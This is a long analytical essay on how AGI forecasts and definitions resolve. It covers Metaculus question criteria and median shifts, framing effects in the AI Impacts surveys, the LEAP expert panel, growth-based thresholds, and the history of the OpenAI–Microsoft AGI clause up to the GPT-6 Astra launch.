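A question with four requirements resolves on the date the last one is met. If the requirements are independent, the chance that all four are met by a given date is the product of their separate chances. If each has a 50% chance of being met by the end of 2027, the question has a 1 in 16 chance, or about 6%, of resolving by then. Its median date is later, when each requirement has an 84% chance of having been met, since 0.84⁴ is about 0.5.

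Some items are less likely to be met than others, and the forecast depends mostly on the least likely one. A forecaster might give three of the items a 95% chance each by the end of 2027, but give the Turing test only 40%, because somebody would have to organise an acceptable one and a machine would have to pass it. Her forecast for the question would then be 0.95³ × 0.4, or 34%. If a much better model made the first three items certain, her forecast would rise by only six points, to 40%. But if a university announced a well-designed contest and she doubled the Turing test item to 80%, her forecast would rise to 69% without any AI system having improved.

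The four items aren't independent, since general progress in AI helps with all of them, but this changes the chance of meeting all four less than one might expect. Given these individual probabilities, that chance can't exceed 40%, the probability of the least likely item, and can't fall below 25%, which is what remains if no two items fail together. However the items are linked, the Turing test accounts for most of the chance of failure.

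Commercial incentives also make it likely that the last item will be one of the least informative. Laboratories work on abilities that customers pay for and on tests that still separate one model from another. The items left on an old checklist therefore tend to be tasks no customer pays for, such as a forty-year-old video game or a contest that has closed. A participant in *Is weakly general AI already possible* argued that if OpenAI could already build a system that met the list, most of the remaining uncertainty would be about when someone would find it worth doing. Forecasting that date partly means predicting when someone will have spare time for the project.

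### A median that stayed two years away

Because the criteria hardly change, readers can follow the forecast over time. The table gives the community's median date for the weakly general AI question on six occasions, and how far in the future that date was at the time.

| When | Median date | Wait from then |
|---|---|---|
| 31 August 2025 | 19 April 2027 | 20 months |
| 30 October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | 24 months |
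| November 2025 | 10 November 2027 | about 24 months |
| 20 June 2026 | 23 June 2028 | 24 months |
| Late July 2026 | 23 August 2028 | 25 months |
| 26 October 2026 | 3 September 2027 | 10 months |

Between August 2025 and July 2026, the median date moved sixteen months later, then most of that shift reversed in three months. The wait column suggests that much of the shift came from the passage of time, since eleven months passed over the same period. From the end of October to late July, forecasters kept expecting the answer in about two years, so the median date moved later as time passed. The shift and its reversal therefore don't necessarily show that forecasters lost faith in AI progress and then recovered it.

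The early end of the forecast moved in the same way. At the end of August 2025, Metaculus forecasters gave a one-in-four chance that the date would fall before 9 January 2026, a little over four months ahead. In June 2026 the equivalent date was 11 November 2026, almost five months ahead. The median had already moved later before August 2025. According to Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, it was once 18 October 2025, which has since passed.

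A forecast date can recede without the forecaster having made a mistake. If all that remains is for somebody to run a test, and the chance of that is the same every month, then a month without a test leaves the expected wait unchanged. The date can even recede by more than a year in a single year. For example, a forecaster might think there is a 60% chance that people care about the checklist, in which case the question has a 50% chance of resolving each year, and a 40% chance that nobody much cares, in which case the yearly chance is 5%. Her median is 2.1 years away. After a year without a resolution, she has good reason to suspect that nobody much cares, and her median is now another 3.6 years away. Her median date has moved back by two and a half years even though her opinion of AI has not changed.

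This explanation overlaps with doubt that anyone will run the tests. Traders on Manifold's market about 2025 shared that doubt. They wondered what would happen if nobody attempted the Loebner test, and whether any laboratory would keep SAT questions out of its training data. The market's creator planned to judge in January 2026 whether he felt the criteria had been met, which is a looser standard than requiring a demonstration.

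The harder question helps to distinguish these readings from a general expectation of slower AI progress, which should have moved both medians later. Between October 2025 and June 2026, the easier question's median moved eight months later, while the harder question's moved four months earlier, from June 2033 to February 2033. Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus Question*, a copy of the harder question from February 2026, gives a median of April 2033, which fits a gradual move earlier. So whatever moved the easier question's median later was probably specific to that question.

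Slower expected progress is a more plausible explanation for the changes in 2025. The harder question's median moved from 4 April 2030 in a copy from February to June 2033 by late October. The easier question's median also shifted six months further into the future between August and October. But forecasters who had answered casually could have produced the same pattern by rereading the criteria and noticing the model car or the limit on SAT exams. The medians alone can't distinguish these explanations because they don't include the forecasters' reasons.

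The reversal in autumn 2026 seems to reflect a change of mind about AI. By 26 October, the Metaculus median was 3 September 2027 for the easier question, about a year earlier than in the summer, and 8 November 2030 for the harder one, over two years earlier. The launch of Astra and a general sense that AI had exceeded expectations might explain the move. Doubts about procedure don't, unless someone had promised to run both sets of tests. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts with eighteen months of results. It found that most groups, Todd included, had expected too little, so any pessimism about progress that delayed the medians in 2025 was badly timed.

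### The fine print and the title

All of this assumes that forecasters answer the question as written, which critics of the Metaculus medians doubt because of the Turing test and the SAT clause. A judge can identify an ordinary chatbot by asking it how to make a chemical weapon, because it will decline in a tone that few people would use. To pass, developers would have to build a version without those habits, a problem that traders in the Kurzweil–Kapor market also saw with honest models. They would also have to train it on fewer than ten SAT exams. The critics find a median only a few years away so unreasonable under those conditions that they conclude many forecasters are answering the title instead, reporting when they expect AI to feel generally intelligent.

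Defenders reply that Metaculus attracts people who enjoy reading detailed criteria. Its scores depend on the resolution, so forecasters who ignore the criteria can expect to lose points. That incentive is weak here because the easier question is scheduled to close on 1 January 2200, and a careless answer may not lower a forecaster's score for years.

Some weak evidence favours the critics. Metaculus lets users list and vote on "key factors" that would change a forecast. In February 2026, the leading entries for the harder question included a war over Taiwan, with 83 votes, and strong American regulation, with 50. Others concerned funding, chips and alignment. None mentioned the model car or the Turing test, the requirements most likely to be met last. But people also vote on these lists for fun. On the easier question, an entry about an AI enrolling at an art school in Vienna received 22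 votes.

The other piece of evidence is the lower quartile of the October 2026 forecast, which was 23 September 2026, a month in the past. This isn't necessarily an error, because the question backdates its answer and a forecaster may believe the committee will eventually decide that a system already announced met the criteria. Taken literally, though, the crowd gave a one-in-four chance that an existing system met all the criteria, including the Loebner test and the SAT clause. That seems high for a strict reader of the rules, but is easier to understand if some forecasters had the question's title in mind, expected a lenient committee or had not updated an old answer.

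Metaculus could test this by showing the same four requirements to two random groups of forecasters, one with the current title and one with a neutral title such as "When will one AI system meet these four conditions?" If the groups gave the same dates, the critics would be wrong. The change from "Artificial General Intelligence" to "weakly general AI" allows a similar comparison, but other events between the earlier and later forecasts could also have changed them.

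### Would a yes mean AGI?

The Manifold market *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* is about whether any system that meets the harder question's criteria will deserve the name AGI. It stays open until Metaculus resolves that question. Its creator will then resolve the market yes if he finds it absurd to call the system AGI, and no if he is comfortable doing so. If he is unsure, he may poll a couple of AI safety researchers he likes. His rough standard is whether fundamental limits, rather than a lack of resources, would prevent the system from running a company, developing medicines or fighting a war.

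In April 2026 the market price implied a 76% chance that the question was too weak. That October, the harder question's median gave it a roughly even chance of resolving by November 2030. If the 76% applied to every date, the chance of a resolution by then with a system that the market's creator would accept as AGI would be about 12% (0.5 × 0.24). But very little money backs the price, the price partly reflects the creator's personal standard for AGI, and an early resolution is more likely than a late one to involve an unimpressive system. The 12% is also not the chance of AGI by that date, because a system the creator would accept might exist without passing the question's model-car test.

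The checklist may be too weak because all its tasks are short. Even the Turing test lasts only two hours, while much paid work consists of projects that run for weeks, in which workers have to notice and fix their early mistakes. A system could pass every test and still be unable to replace most office workers. Defenders of the checklist emphasize that it requires a single unified system. They argue that a system that can chat, program, answer expert questions and build a model from a manual, without having been designed for just those tasks, would be able to do many others. This argument is less persuasive now than it was in 2020, because single models already cover much of that range and people who know what they can do still disagree about whether to call them AGI.

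The same checklist can also be too strict. A system that did all the world's desk work but could not operate a robot would change the economy enormously without resolving the harder question. In the formula for converting a belief into a stated forecast, P(yes | no event) and 1 − P(yes | event) may both be large. A reader who wants to know when AI will transform the economy therefore can't tell whether to move the median earlier or later.

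### The case for leaving the criteria alone

The best argument for these questions is that their requirements were fixed before anyone knew which would prove easy. Critics of AI have often been accused of changing the standard, by deciding that a task never required intelligence once a machine can do it. Optimists can change it too, by announcing that whatever the newest model does is what they meant by AGI. A fixed list makes both harder. Anyone who said in 2020 that Winograd schemas or school mathematics would take decades was wrong about those items, and can't now claim to have meant something else. Fixed criteria also allow median forecasts to be compared over time. Without them, a later date might only reflect a harder question.

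Metaculus has loosened one of the criteria. The wording that Manifold copied required at least 75% accuracy in every subject of the Hendrycks exam as well as a 90% average, but the copy from February 2026 requires only the average. The change was probably sensible, and it is small compared with the model car, but it made the harder question easier after people had forecast on it. Criteria may also be applied differently even when their wording stays the same. Anthony and his two experts will have to decide what would have won a medal that no longer exists, and they will do so while judging a particular system, after hearing the arguments about whether it is AGI.

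Four separate questions would keep the benefit of fixed criteria and lose less information. Metaculus already runs separate questions on related feats, and the original text of the easier question mentions one on *Montezuma's Revenge*. Forecasters who had given a date for each item could have received scores for Winograd schemas and the exam questions by now, while the questions on the Turing test and the model car stayed open. Under the present arrangement, none of the roughly 1,800 people who have forecast weakly general AI over more than six years has a score for it.

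## Expert surveys and panels: one milestone in several wordings

The AI Impacts surveys give researchers a definition of two or three sentences, whereas Metaculus forecasters work from long lists of criteria, and nobody is responsible for judging whether the researchers were right. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, first ran its survey in 2016 and repeated it in 2022, 2023 and 2024. Its best-known result is the year by which AI researchers see an even chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), but every round has produced two such years, decades apart, for what looks like the same event.

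### Who answered, and what they were asked

AI Impacts surveys researchers who have recently published at leading AI conferences and journals. In 2016, 352 researchers replied, about a fifth of those contacted, according to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). The 2023 round covered six venues and drew 2,778 replies, 15% of those invited. Grace and colleagues paid participants and revealed little about the subject beforehand, to avoid mainly attracting people with strong views on AI's future. Only 7.6% of participants had thought extensively about when AI would become smarter than people.

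The HLMI milestone is reached when machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. A second question, about "full automation of labour", is about occupations. An occupation is fully automatable when unaided machines can do it better and more cheaply than people, and labour is fully automated when every occupation is fully automatable. For both questions, respondents were to judge feasibility, not adoption, and to ignore cases where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury.

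Grace and colleagues also varied how people expressed their answers. Half the respondents saw fixed years, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and gave a probability for each. The other half saw fixed probabilities of 10%, 50% and 90% and gave the number of years until the milestone would reach each one.

Each respondent supplies three points on a curve. Grace and colleagues fitted a gamma distribution, a smooth curve with two adjustable parameters, to each person's points. They then averaged the curves and found the year in which the average reached 50%. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both the fitting and the averaging involve judgement calls. A curve with two parameters usually can't pass exactly through three points. Every gamma curve also eventually climbs to 100%, so a respondent who thinks full automation may never happen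 is counted as expecting it very late.

| Answers collected | Even chance of HLMI | Even chance of full automation | Gap | Second wait divided by first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years | 2.7 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years | 3.7 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years | 3.9 |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years | 4.1 |

The last row comes from a survey published in September 2026 and summarised in Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report. AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations, received 2,052 replies and analysed 1,580 of them after excluding replies from people it had invited by mistake. The answers were more than eighteen months old when the survey was published. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at the venues AI Impacts samples from.

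The gap between the two answers fell from 104 to 56 years between 2022 and 2024 because researchers roughly halved their expected waits for both milestones. The wait for full automation remained about four times as long as the wait for HLMI, so the two answers did not converge in relative terms.

### Why the two dates differ

An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they should be able to do every occupation too. Full automation should therefore come no later than HLMI. This includes a manager's job, even though she decides which tasks matter and answers for the result, because deciding what matters is also a task and the definitions exclude any advantage that comes simply from being human.

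Only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption, so someone who feared a war or a collapse could consistently give full automation a later date. The 2023 curve for HLMI passes 10% in 2027 and 50% in 2047, which puts it near 30% in 2037, when the curve for full automation reaches 10%. But disruption alone would explain this gap only if respondents saw about a two-in-three chance that it would halt progress before 2037.

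The order of the questions is a better candidate explanation. Before they gave a date for full automation, respondents estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They also had to name an occupation that would be among the last to go, so they reached the final question with a hard case in mind. In the 2024 preprint of the survey, Grace and colleagues suggest that people may also have thought of physical work when asked about occupations but not when asked about tasks. The occupations they named give this little support. Respondents apparently thought more of work like their own than of physical work such as plumbing. Computer and mathematical jobs were the largest group, with 91 answers, followed by the sciences with 77 and then healthcare.

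The preprint also raises the possibility that some respondents read "full automation" as requiring employers to have adopted the machines, despite the instruction about feasibility. Those respondents would have been forecasting a different, later event. The published answers don't show how many respondents read the question this way.

The early date for HLMI also needs explaining. In 2023, respondents gave AI an even chance of proving theorems worthy of top mathematics journals within 22 years, and of solving a famous open problem in mathematics within 27. They gave HLMI, which requires AI to do every task, an even chance within 24 years. Few human workers can solve famous open problems, so doing so may not count as one of the tasks. Even so, two years is a short time to get from publishable theorems to everything else. Many respondents may have taken "every task" to mean most of the tasks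 they could think of.

An earlier comparison suggests something similar. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), based on a 2019 survey, used a milestone that required machines to do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. This was easier than the milestone in the 2016 survey, which required every task. Hadshar's comparison of published timelines lists an even-chance date of 2060 for the easier milestone and 2061 for the harder one. The two samples differed, but respondents who attended closely to the definitions should have given the easier milestone a clearly earlier date.

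The cleanest evidence about framing comes from the two answer formats, because respondents were randomly assigned to them and the event and its definition stayed the same. In 2023, respondents who were given probabilities and asked for years put an even chance of HLMI 17 years away, while those who were given years and asked for probabilities put it 34 years away. The headline date of 2047 combines the two formats, which separately give 2040 and 2057, and Grace and colleagues don't know which is more accurate. If changing the format can double the estimated wait, asking about occupations instead of tasks, after a different set of questions, might well quadruple it.

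Dates also make the gap look larger than it is. The curve for full automation takes 79 years to rise from 10% to 50%, about half a percentage point a year, while the HLMI curve rises two points a year. If everybody became five points more confident, the date for full automation would be ten years earlier and the date for HLMI two and a half years earlier. The probability for 2047 is 50% for HLMI and perhaps 15% to 20% for full automation. That is still a large difference for two events that should arrive together, but it is easier to imagine a change of wording producing a gap of 30 points than one of 69 years.

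These results fit best with the view that most respondents had no settled credence about either date and worked one out from whatever the question brought to mind. More than nine in ten had not thought extensively about the timing. But their answers weren't arbitrary. Between 2022 and 2023, HLMI moved 13 years earlier and full automation 48 years earlier. Grace and colleagues tested both shifts in the fixed-probability format and found them too large to put down to chance. Researchers had evidently come to believe that AI was advancing faster than they had thought, and they held that belief more firmly than any particular date.

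Another result suggests that the HLMI date is closer than the full automation date to what respondents think about progress. Grace and colleagues asked them how much of the distance to human-level performance their own research area had covered since they entered it. If progress continued at the same rate, the median area would reach human level in 19 years, which is close to the 24 years for HLMI and far from the 93 for full automation. But it would take longer for all areas to reach human level than for a typical one, so the forecast for "every task" should be later than 19 years, though nobody knows by how much.

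The survey can't show that any respondent gave contradictory answers. The HLMI question had 1,714 answers and the full-automation question had 774, which suggests the questions went to separate groups. If AI Impacts asked the same people both questions and showed them their answers side by side, those who had misjudged one question would presumably correct their answer, and those who had two events in mind could explain the difference.

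### What an unresolved survey can show

None of the dates in these surveys is likely to provide a clear test of the HLMI forecasts. The 2023 respondents gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2027. If 2028 arrives without it, someone who had equally trusted the respondents and a sceptic who gave it no chance should favour the sceptic by only 10 to 9. Forecasts for later dates take longer to test, and people could still dispute the evidence because the definition depends on what is "feasible".

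The narrower milestones could have been easier to resolve. The 2023 survey covered 39 tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a good high-school history essay, and some of these are easy to check. But Grace and colleagues kept every task from 2016 whether or not they thought a machine had already done it, so respondents could give a future date to something that had already happened. Of the 18 tasks that can be compared with 2016, 15 had later forecast dates in 2023, even though the forecast date for HLMI was 14 years earlier. This pattern is odd if people build their HLMI forecast from forecasts for individual tasks, though it isn't strictly a contradiction, because HLMI depends on the hardest tasks rather than the typical one.

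A survey of this kind can measure opinion in a defined group. With the wording held fixed, a shift of 13 years in one year is informative even if neither date is believable. Randomly assigning respondents to question formats shows how much the format affects their answers. Grace and colleagues point out that forecasters who disagree this widely can't all be near the truth. An average of many poor guesses can still be good, but Grace and colleagues count the framing effects as evidence against trusting the average here. They also cite a much more extreme case, in which the public's estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of almost a million, depending on whether respondents first saw example odds for unlikely events.

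### A majority of panelists as the resolver

A newer project has at least given its AGI question a resolver. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) introduces LEAP, which surveys computer scientists, economists and other specialists every month, along with superforecasters and members of the public. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, its organisers asked for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP's panelists will agree that AGI exists. They also asked when this would happen, if it did. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

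- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms the 90th-percentile professional of 2025 on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks that such professionals perform.
- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

This leaves out physical work, which HLMI includes, and it allows the machine to cost more than a person. But the system has to be on sale, so a secret laboratory model would not count. The median expert gave an 80% chance of majority agreement before 2100. Assuming it happens, the median year was 2050, with a quarter of the probability before 2039 and three quarters before 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

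If we treat the medians as one person's forecast, the chance of agreement by 2050 is 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%, so the 2050 date does not mean that experts think AGI is more likely than not by then. The overall chance reaches 50% around 2057, when the conditional chance reaches 62.5% (0.5 / 0.8).

Resolving a question by majority vote has advantages. Someone who could see the future could answer it by counting the votes. A yes doesn't depend on an obsolete chatbot prize, or on a laboratory running a test it has no commercial reason to run. Panelists can consider things that nobody thought to put in a checklist, and one eccentric judge matters much less among hundreds than on a committee of three.

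The drawback is that the stated forecast is now about future opinion. LEAP has to survive for decades, and whoever recruits its members will influence the result. Some panelists will also be voting on an outcome they forecast themselves. Panelists will need to know which definition to apply, because a footnote in the institute's announcement describes AGI as beating "the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks", which is much harder than beating the 90th percentile.

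Experts' standards may also rise as systems improve. Suppose that AI is 12 units short of what the median panelist would accept today, and that it gains one unit a year. With a fixed standard, the vote succeeds in 12 years. If the standard rises by half a unit a year, the gap closes half as fast and the vote succeeds in 24 years. If the standard rises as fast as the systems improve, the vote never succeeds. A panelist who in 2026 expects a system to satisfy the written definition by 2038, but expects her colleagues to keep raising their standards, could therefore forecast 2050. Another who expects AGI itself in 2050, and trusts colleagues to stick to the definition, would forecast the same year.

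The definition prevents this in part, because it measures AI against human performance in 2025, and that standard doesn't rise when professionals get better at their jobs with AI's help. The definition is less clear about which tasks count. An occupation might have 100 equally important tasks, of which AI can do 80. If employers hand 60 of those 80 to machines, people perform only the other 40 tasks, and AI can do 20 of them. A panelist who looks at the job as it exists after the change would score AI at 50%, down from 80%, although AI can do the same tasks as before. If employers keep handing over the tasks that machines do well, AI could stay below the 90% threshold for a very long time.

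Standards can also fall. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian news report, describes an October 2026 Cybernews poll of 103 researchers who had contributed to papers on AI, in which 22.3% said that AGI already existed. The poll defined AGI loosely, roughly as a system that matches a well-trained person on a wide range of intellectual tasks, including ones it was not trained for. A small commercial poll is poor evidence of what the field thinks, but it does show that a noticeable minority will already say yes to an easier wording, and some of them might also say yes when voting on a harder one.

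The Forecasting Research Institute could measure drift in panelists' standards for AGI by giving them the same descriptions of a few imaginary systems every year and asking whether each system would be AGI. If the share answering yes for one system fell from 60% to 40%, standards would have risen, and readers could allow for that when interpreting the vote.

Forecasts about a panel are also easy to misread, and the institute misread the answers to an earlier LEAP question. Panelists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress, then estimated what percentage of the panel would choose each one at the end of 2030 as the best match for events. The institute reported these percentages as if they were probabilities of the scenarios. It revised its report after critics objected, including in the forum post *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*.

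The share of a panel that a forecaster expects to vote for an outcome can differ widely from the probability she gives that outcome. Suppose she thinks there is a 30% chance of rapid progress, and expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 5% to choose it otherwise. Her average expected share is 30.5% (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.05), but the most likely share is 5%, and she could reasonably report either. A colleague who is certain that progress will be moderate, but expects the panel to be confused about it, might also answer 30%. The AGI question avoids this problem because it asks for the probability that the share passes one half.

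### World output as the test

Economic statistics can be used to resolve a forecast without asking anyone whether AGI exists. The institute tried both approaches in a 2022 tournament on long-term risks, with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, and in a follow-up survey between November 2022 and February 2023. The survey offered no rewards for accuracy and no discussion between forecasters. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives medians for several wordings. In the table, "domain experts" are the experts who specialise in AI.

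| Wording | Superforecasters | All experts | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nick Bostrom affirms by 2050 that AGI exists (tournament) | 21% | 45.5% | 46% |
| AGI by 2070 (follow-up) | 13% | 25% | 20% |
| Transformative AI by 2070 (follow-up) | 3.8% | 16% | 15% |
| World output grows more than 15% in a year by 2100 (follow-up) | 3% | 10% | 5% |
| The same growth question (tournament) | 2.75% | 16.9% | 25% |

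The follow-up counted transformative AI as having arrived once a year's world output, adjusted for inflation, was more than 15% above the highest output of any earlier full year. The growth question used the same threshold but didn't mention AI. Both rows therefore describe the same event, with deadlines thirty years apart. Anything that happens by 2070 has also happened by 2100, so the 2100 figure should be at least as high as the 2070 figure. But it is lower in all three groups, and for domain experts it is a third of the 2070 figure.

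Taking medians can't produce this reversal by itself, because if every participant had given 2100 at least as high a probability as 2070, the median for 2100 would have been at least as high too. The numbers of respondents match (78, 58 and 23), so presumably the same people answered both questions, and some of them must have contradicted themselves. The label is probably the cause. Under the heading "transformative AI", people think about AI, which was impressing many people that winter after the launch of ChatGPT. When the question mentions only growth, they think of a world economy that usually grows by about 3% a year. This is better evidence that forecasters respond to a question's title rather than its criterion than anything available for Metaculus, because here the criterion was identical and apparently the same people saw both versions.

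The gap between the AGI and growth forecasts is easier to defend. The follow-up counted any scenario as AGI if cheap AI can fully substitute for human labour in it, or powers a comparably profound transformation. Someone could expect that and still doubt that output would rise by 15% in a single year, since laws, energy shortages or customers' preferences might slow AI's effects. Dividing the median growth forecast by the median AGI forecast gives a rough estimate, which suggests that superforecasters expected such growth in about three in ten of the futures with AGI by 2070, and experts in about six in ten. If so, the two groups disagreed about economics as well as AI.

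Bostrom's row shows the opposite pattern. He is a philosopher known for his work on superintelligence, and the tournament question resolved on his opinion alone. Superforecasters gave a 21% chance that he would say by 2050 that AGI exists, but only a 13% chance that AGI as the follow-up defined it would exist by 2070. Far fewer people answered the Bostrom question (between 26 and 31 superforecasters and about a dozen experts), so the comparison is rough. Still, the difference is consistent with forecasters expecting Bostrom to accept something well short of a full substitute for human labour.

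As a resolver, a statistical agency has advantages over Bostrom or a panel because it publishes its figures for other reasons and nobody there has a stake in whether AGI has arrived. The question's wording also rules out growth that only recovers lost output. If world output fell from 100 to 80 in a slump and then rose to 96 in a year, it would have grown by 20%, but the question would stay open because 96 is below the required 115.

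Other weaknesses are harder to remove. Statisticians can't calculate a full year's growth until the year ends, and agencies keep revising their estimates for years afterwards. An early figure of 15.3% could become 14.8%, and the resolver would have to decide which to use. Measured world growth also depends on how statisticians combine national currencies and how they value products that improve quickly or cost nothing, and AI could make both kinds of product much more common. The threshold also doesn't identify a cause, so 15% growth from cheap fusion power would resolve a "transformative AI" question as a yes.

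The threshold also excludes much of what people mean by transformation. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, LEAP's experts gave, on average, a 35% chance that by 2040 AI will rank at least as high as agriculture on a ten-level scale of technological importance. That is more than twice the 16% chance that the 2022 experts gave to record growth by 2070. The two figures come from different panels and years and use different kinds of average, and opinions of AI rose in between, but part of the difference probably comes from asking experts to rate AI's importance instead of predicting economic growth. The growth criterion fails most plainly if AI causes a disaster, because world output would fall and a forecaster who had given transformative AI a high probability would receive the same bad score as if nothing had happened.

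## OpenAI's AGI clause and the claim made for GPT-6 Astra

Unlike statistical agencies, OpenAI and Microsoft for several years had a large stake in any ruling that AGI had arrived. From 2019, their agreements gave Microsoft certain rights only until OpenAI achieved AGI, so such a ruling would have helped OpenAI and hurt Microsoft. The companies changed their test for AGI more than once and stopped using it in April 2026. Four months later, OpenAI's president told reporters that people might come to see the company's newest model, GPT-6 Astra, as the arrival of AGI.

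### From a charter to a contract

OpenAI's 2018 Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". As Business Standard points out, this requires a system to be capable across many kinds of work and to do it without somebody directing each step. A 2024 copy of OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* uses a looser wording, "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", which a system could satisfy even if it were too expensive to replace anyone. Fortune (2026) paraphrased OpenAI's definition as covering "all economically valuable work", a much higher bar than "most".

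The Charter does not name anyone to decide whether a system meets its definition of AGI. It also promises that if a safety-conscious rival comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing and help, typically once the rival has "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". Someone would have to forecast that probability and decide what counts as "success", and two honest people with the same evidence could disagree on either.

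*Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the clause's wording from 2019, when OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. According to the trade site AI Productivity, Microsoft's commercial licence would become void if OpenAI's board determined that the company had built AGI. The decision therefore belonged to the board of the company that stood to gain from declaring AGI, while Microsoft would keep its licence for as long as the board did nothing. But OpenAI needed outside capital to pay for computing power, so the board had a practical reason not to cut off a major backer.

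A later version of the clause used profit as a test for AGI. In December 2024 the news site The Information reported on an undisclosed agreement from the previous year, under which OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion in all. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes this condition as an addition to wording much like the Charter's. The condition protected Microsoft, because OpenAI could not end the licence until its systems could generate those profits. At the time OpenAI was losing money and expected no annual profit until 2029.

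An accountant could check whether a company has earned $100 billion in profit, but the reported wording concerns the ability to earn it, which somebody would have to estimate in advance. Profit is also a loose proxy for AGI. A company might earn $100 billion from a popular chatbot that falls well short of the Charter's definition, or build AGI and earn little because rivals with similar systems keep prices down.

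In October 2025, *The next chapter of the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership* (OpenAI, 2025) announced that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI, so, as TechRadar noted, OpenAI could no longer declare AGI on its own. OpenAI didn't say in the announcement who would appoint the panel, what definition its members would apply or how many of them would have to agree. The panel would act only after OpenAI had declared AGI, so OpenAI could still prevent a finding that AGI had been reached by not making a declaration.

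If the panel had confirmed AGI, OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft would have ended. Microsoft would also have lost its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods, though these were due to expire after 2030 anyway. Microsoft's exclusive rights also ran only until AGI. But Microsoft would have kept its rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, including models built after AGI, so confirmation would have been less drastic for Microsoft than under the original clause.

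OpenAI paid Microsoft 20% of its revenue, according to *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft*. A finding that OpenAI had reached AGI would therefore have saved it $2 billion on every $10 billion of revenue. Microsoft's stake of roughly 27% in OpenAI only partly reduced the conflict of interest. About $0.54 billion of the saving would have come back to Microsoft through its shares, leaving it with a net loss of about $1.46 billion before tax.

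In February 2026 OpenAI and Microsoft said in a joint statement, published by Microsoft, that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for applying it had not changed. On 27 April they changed the terms. OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft (2026) both state that OpenAI's payments will continue through 2030 at the same percentage, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", and that Microsoft will keep its licence through 2032 but lose its exclusivity. Neither of the April statements mentions AGI. Willison inferred that the AGI clause no longer applied. According to the newsletter Tech Trenches, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, later told reporters that there was "no contractual AGI triggering anymore".

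Since then the contract has assigned no one to decide whether OpenAI has reached AGI, because nothing in it depends on the answer. OpenAI can no longer escape a payment by declaring AGI, which removes one motive for exaggeration, but no panel will check such a declaration. A claim of AGI can still attract customers and investors. The newsletter Tech Trenches notes that the Astra launch came 129 days after the amendment, and that OpenAI confirmed a confidential filing for a stock-market listing in between. It concedes that this sequence of dates is not evidence of a motive.

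### What Brockman said, and what OpenAI published

Brockman spoke to reporters for the launch on 3 September 2026. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports his main remark most fully. He expected that in a couple of years people would date the creation of AGI to around the time of the launch, and added, "I think it might be about this model". According to Fortune, he also thought it "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", and reasonable to call Astra the first AGI model. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that he left users to decide whether Astra qualified, and closed the briefing with the words quoted in its headline.

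When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, Brockman answered that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a New Stack article that Siegler quotes. Tech Trenches also quotes him as saying, "For me personally, I do think we're there." He evidently believed it more likely than not that AGI had arrived, but he gave this as his own view and declined to declare it for the company.

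About five months earlier, in a transcript on the site Versolexis, Brockman had called it "extremely clear" that AGI would come within the next couple of years. He expected it to be "jagged", or uneven, but able to do almost any intellectual task that people do on a computer. In its forum notice for the launch, *Introducing GPT-6-Astra*, OpenAI promises, "Anything you can do on a computer, Astra can do for you." Brockman could reasonably think that his forecast had come true by the standard he had set. But he was judging his own forecast, and his standard requires only that AI can do the tasks, whereas the Charter requires it to outperform people at them.

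OpenAI's launch announcement calls Astra "the world's most intelligent and aligned model". "AGI" appears only in benchmark names, and the announcement does not argue that Astra meets the Charter's definition. News outlets could therefore give conflicting accounts of the launch. The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) reported that Brockman had told journalists Astra qualified. Android Authority's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reported that OpenAI "isn't officially calling Astra AGI".

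Sam Altman called AGI "not a super useful term" in August 2025. A few months later, he and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, set the goal of a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028. The Decoder reports that they planned to "define what that means" at that point, instead of trying to "satisfy everyone with a definition of AGI". A narrower goal may well be easier to check, unless the company pursuing it waits until the deadline to define it.

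### ARC-AGI-3 under two set-ups

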